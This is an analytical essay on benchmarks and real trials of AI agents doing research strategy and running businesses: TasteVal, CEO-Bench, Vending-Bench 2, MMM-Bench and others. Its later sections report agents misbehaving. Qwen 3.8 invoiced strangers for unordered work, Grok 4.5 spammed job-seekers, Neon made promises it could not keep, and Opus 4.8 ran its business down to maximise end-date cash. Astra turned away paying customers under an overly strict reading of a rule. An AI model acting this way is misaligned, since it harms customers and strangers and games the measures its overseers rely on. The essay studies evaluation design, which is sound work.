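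This is some evidence against a pessimistic reading of the survival formula, because a day of programming involves many steps that could go wrong. But the time horizon measures how much work a task takes, not how long its result takes to appear. A program that takes eight hours to write may take a minute to test, while a pricing decision that takes an hour may need two years to show its full effect. In Barak and Edelman's terms, writing software is a short-term goal however long it takes. They predicted rapid progress at programming for AI engineers, so that progress doesn't test their claim about AI chief executives.

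*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well an AI decides what experiment to run next, a skill closer to strategy. The researchers created eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The AI under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. The best human attempt at each problem was the benchmark. Every attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip.

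Each model's score was a multiplier, which measured how many times less computing it needed than the expert to reach the same result. A model that took 20 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40 had a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts'.

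The problems in TasteVal were new and unpublished, so the models had to apply what they had learned elsewhere. This supports Ngo's prediction that skills would transfer to unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't show that they transfer to slower ones. Scoring an attempt usually took less than ten minutes, so the models could correct a poor choice many times within one attempt.

Jaffe and Sherburn also removed the score from four of the problems, so the models had to judge their own progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so these figures understate how the models would compare with people who also had no scores. Still, removing the score seemed to halve the models' efficiency, and a company strategist has no such score to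 consult.

The models were also worse than the experts at recognising luck. The experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This habit would do much more harm in business, where results vary more and repeating a decision can take a year.

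None of the 540 final AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a truly new component. Most tuned or combined known methods. This is weak evidence that AI lacks originality, because none of the human experts' submissions contained a truly new component either.

TasteVal gave the models their problems, but a research director also has to decide which problems are worth years of work. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. People also struggle to agree on which projects are best. The AI company Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers. Anthropic estimated that human researchers agree with those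 answers 77% of the time.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI research proposals with the papers that researchers go on to publish. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing, the AI proposals matched those papers much less well than the human papers matched one another. The AI agents were fairly good at finding the directions a field would take but worse at turning them into the specific approaches that researchers pursued. This test has to wait only for publication. Like researchers' preferences between proposals, it does not show which projects would eventually turn out best, because a published paper can still turn out to be a dead end.

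## What do tests of AI agents running businesses show?

Several groups have put AI agents in charge of companies and tracked how much money they made or lost, because a company's bank balance is easier to measure than the quality of a proposal. Most of these companies are simulated, since a simulation can cover a year of business in much less time. The few real trials have mostly lasted only days. In one demanding simulation, following a short list of fixed rules earned more than any AI model did. In the newest real trial, all 15 AI-run businesses lost money, and the model that lost the least made no sales.

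### A software company for 500 simulated days

CEO-Bench, which researchers at Princeton released in June 2026, gives an AI agent a fictional software company and $1 million. For 500 simulated days, the agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and negotiates with large customers. The agent's score is the cash it holds at the end. At the start of each simulated week, the agent loses its record of what it has done, except for a file of notes it writes for itself.

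The agent cannot see what customers want. Each customer has a private budget and a minimum acceptable quality that rises with the price. Bills fall due every 30 days, and a customer who finds no acceptable plan cancels. Some of the 26 customer groups stay hidden until the agent pays for market research. Research projects take an unpredictable amount of time to finish, and rivals keep raising customers' expectations.

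Many of the simulator's rules delay the consequences of a decision. For example, it updates each customer's satisfaction daily:

satisfaction = λ × yesterday's satisfaction + (1 − λ) × today's experience

Suppose λ is 0.95, and the agent fills the product with advertisements that change a customer's daily experience from +10 to −10. Advertising income starts at once. Satisfaction takes about 13.5 days to fall below zero, and until then the customer still improves the company's reputation. After that, the customer damages it, and fewer new customers arrive.

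In the latest results, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million. Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million. A simple program that doesn't use AI ended with $15.8 million, more than any model. It keeps its prices fixed and sells to one group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for them and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising. It stops this spending if its cash falls to $100,000.

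The program's designers ran 24 versions through the full 500 days and reported the best, so they could choose a strategy by its long-run result, while an agent has to find one during a single run. The program also has the best advertising channel built in, but the agents have to identify it from sales records. Still, any of the models could have followed a similar strategy and earned much more.

Runs of the same model also differed enormously. An earlier version of the results covers ten models with three runs each.

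| | Bankrupt runs (of 3) | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | $27.8 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $21.3 million |
| Rule-based program | – | $15.8 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | $0.39 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | $0.10 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | $0.07 million |
| Five other models | 3 each | $0 |

Two models beat the program in that version. One of them, Opus 4.8, no longer beats it in the latest version. The dollar figures from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

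If a bankruptcy counts as zero, GPT-5.5 averaged $7.1 million, less than half of what the program earned. This average matters more than the best of the three runs because an owner who hired the model would get only one run. All the runs used the same random seed, which determines the simulator's chance events, so a strategy could have done well because it suited that seed. *YC-Bench*, a simulation of a year at a start-up, runs each of its 12 models on three seeds.

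### Did an early lead last?

Early cash was a poor guide to final cash in the most successful runs. Cash in Fable 5's best run fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 because the company was paying for advertising, development and servers before it had received much from customers. In the earlier results, Opus 4.8's best run held $1.27 million on day 77, when 99% of its eventual profit was still to come. Opus 4.8's own projections were also too uncertain to show how well it was doing, ranging from about −$8 million to about $30 million for 26 weeks later.

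Very bad starts were more informative, since a bankrupt company cannot recover. Grok 4.20 never lasted beyond day 37.

In the two models' best runs, Opus 4.8 had more customers than GPT-5.5 early on but none by the middle of the simulation, while GPT-5.5 kept its customers to the end. Opus 4.8 still finished with more cash, so comparing customer numbers would have ranked the two correctly early on but incorrectly later.

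However, that ranking depends on the simulation ending on day 500. According to its notes, Opus 4.8 switched midway to "harvesting", cutting costs and changing little else. The ranking counted only cash, so its lack of customers did not count against it. GPT-5.5 finished $6.5 million behind but still had a working business. If a buyer would have paid over $6.5 million more for that business than for Opus 4.8's, GPT-5.5 had the better long-run result.

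The designers also ran a 50-day version and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. Only GPT-5.5 made a profit, although Opus 4.8 had the best result over 500 days. This suggests that a short contest could have a different winner, but it is not the same as checking the long runs on day 50, because the agents knew about the deadline.

Early forecasting skill may be a better sign of later success than early cash. Each week, the agents predicted their cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, the models that later did best made smaller errors, and Opus 4.8 was the most accurate. With only two clear successes among ten models, this pattern could easily be chance. The designers have released the history of every run, so other researchers could check how closely the rankings on day 50 or day 100 match the final one.

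### A year with a vending machine

Early results should be more reliable in a business that earns its money back quickly. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in commercial roles, simulates such a business in *Vending-Bench 2*. Each agent gets $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

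These were the top five models in late September 2026, by average balance over five runs:

| Model | Balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* overview. GPT-6 Astra earned roughly a quarter of that. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month.

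Fable 5's average balance rose fairly steadily to about $5,700 after some early swings. Once an agent has found good suppliers and popular products, it can keep restocking the machine and collecting the profit. CEO-Bench requires large investments that pay off much later, so agents' balances there swing more widely.

Models also rank differently in the two simulations. Fable 5's $5,700 would not have reached the top ten on the September leaderboard, yet Fable 5 was one of only three models to make money in CEO-Bench. Opus 4.7 came third with the vending machine but lost more than 60% of its money in its best CEO-Bench run. A model's success in a business with quick returns is therefore weak evidence that it can run one with slow returns.

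### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs began a trial of *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) with real customers. The benchmark lets AI models invent their own businesses and ranks them by profit. Three models newer than those in CEO-Bench each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. The agents had bank accounts, websites and email, but could not contact strangers to sell to them. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy, and offer something customers could not get from a chatbot.

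| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Astra came first because it spent so little, including only $65 per business on advertising, but a model that did nothing would have lost $0 and beaten all three. Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Astra also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away.

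Luck could also explain the order of the top two. Astra's and Fable's average losses differ by $113, but with five businesses each and such varied results, the standard error of that difference is about $88. The difference is 1.3 standard errors, well short of the usual threshold of two.

Ranking firms by profit over 77 hours favours those that spend little, because the costs of starting a business come before its benefits. Suppose two firms each spend $200 on the first day. The first then earns $10 a day, and the second never sells anything. After 77 hours, the first firm is down $168 and the second is down $200, while a firm that spent nothing has lost nothing. The first firm breaks even on day 20 and is $3,450 ahead after a year. The trial would have ranked it below the firm that spent nothing, and its $32 lead over the second firm would be too small to notice among losses that vary by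 hundreds of dollars.

The results show how misleading early profit might be. Fable's funeral-programme business had the highest revenue of the 15, at $338, and also the largest loss. It may have wasted money on advertisements or spent it finding out which ones worked. Either would produce a loss in the first three days.

Fable's sales are a better guide to its prospects than its losses. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Its five businesses took in $698 and spent about $1,711. At a 4% purchase rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, almost enough to break even, assuming the extra sales were the same average size and cost nothing to fulfil. This estimate suggests that Fable's main problem was persuading visitors to buy, but it doesn't show whether Fable would have learned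 to do so by February.

The holiday season also makes the results harder to generalize. One of Fable's businesses was called Santa Picked Up, and good sales in early December would have been weak evidence of how it would sell in January.

### When a short deadline rewards bad behaviour

A short trial can also reward an agent for taking money now in ways that cause problems later. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as they could, "starting now". In 72 hours they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Grok 4.5 sent repeated sales emails to people who had posted online that they were looking for work. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered.

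Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and stopped both agents. If a few strangers had paid before anyone stepped in, Qwen would probably have won on profit. The refunds, complaints and legal trouble would have come after the 72 hours ended. MMM-Bench's rules on refunds and contacting strangers remove only some of this temptation. Neon promised customers things it did not yet have, which could bring in a sale on the first day and a dispute a week later.

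### Simulated time against real time

Simulations let researchers study long-run results cheaply. Opus 4.8's best 500-day run in CEO-Bench cost $213 in computing. Researchers can repeat a run, change one rule and compare the results. They can also give every model the same market and see how each strategy turns out, which nobody can do with a real company.

But the results depend on rules that the designers chose. In CEO-Bench, when an agent improves its product, rivals raise customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the total improvement. The task became significantly easier when the designers weakened the rivals, and much easier when they removed them. Nobody knows which setting is closest to a real software market. The simulator reduces a product to a single measure of quality, so it cannot reward an agent for thinking of a feature that customers didn't know they wanted. It also leaves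 out fundraising, security and legal compliance.

Models performed worse and took fewer actions in CEO-Bench when they ran inside Claude Code and Codex, two popular coding tools. A low score may therefore reflect the tools as well as the model's judgement.

A trial with real customers needs no assumptions about them. MMM-Bench could show that people will pay for same-day funeral programmes, whereas a simulator would include that demand only if its designers had thought of it. But a real trial runs in real time, so collecting 500 days of evidence takes 500 days.

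Some real tests have run for longer. Anthropic and Andon Labs moved from simulated vending machines to a small shop in Anthropic's office to see whether the results would carry over. Fortune (2026) quotes Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying that after six months the business was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". After a year, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." This is only one business, Petersson was judging his own company's project, and a shop inside an AI company's office has unusually sympathetic customers. But his account shows why three days may be too short to judge an AI manager.

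Andon Labs has also put an agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) bases its headline on the café's first two weeks. Novelty could explain much of that early trade, and two weeks is too short to show whether customers come back.

### What a longer real test would need

A better trial would last long enough for an ordinary investment to pay off, probably at least a year for a small online business. It would also include more businesses. Given how much losses varied in MMM-Bench, a trial would need about 24 businesses per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $113 between Astra and Fable. Over a year, chance differences between businesses would have more time to grow, so a gap of that size would be even harder to detect.

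Profit alone would be an incomplete score, even after a year. The organisers would have to add the value of whatever each business still had at the end, such as regular customers or unsold stock, and subtract unpaid refunds and other debts. Otherwise an agent could win by running the business down in the final months, as Opus 4.8 may have done in CEO-Bench. The organisers would also have to keep closed businesses in the averages.

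The accounts should also include computing costs. MMM-Bench left them out, but in Bottleneck Labs' trial the agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent only $360 on everything else. The computing cost $400 per agent for three days, or almost $49,000 a year at that rate. Few businesses that start with $1,000 earn enough to cover that, although cheaper models might work.

The trial would also need comparison groups. People could run some of the businesses with the same money and rules, and a simple program could run others. Because a good idea can succeed under poor management, the organisers could prepare a list of business ideas and randomly assign them to the AI models, the people and the program. This would measure management alone, and a separate trial could test how well each model chooses ideas.

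If the organisers recorded sales, purchase rates and repeat custom every week, they could also learn which early measures predicted profit a year later, which might allow later trials to be shorter. The models would be a year old by then, so the organisers would have to check that the same measures predicted profit for newer ones.
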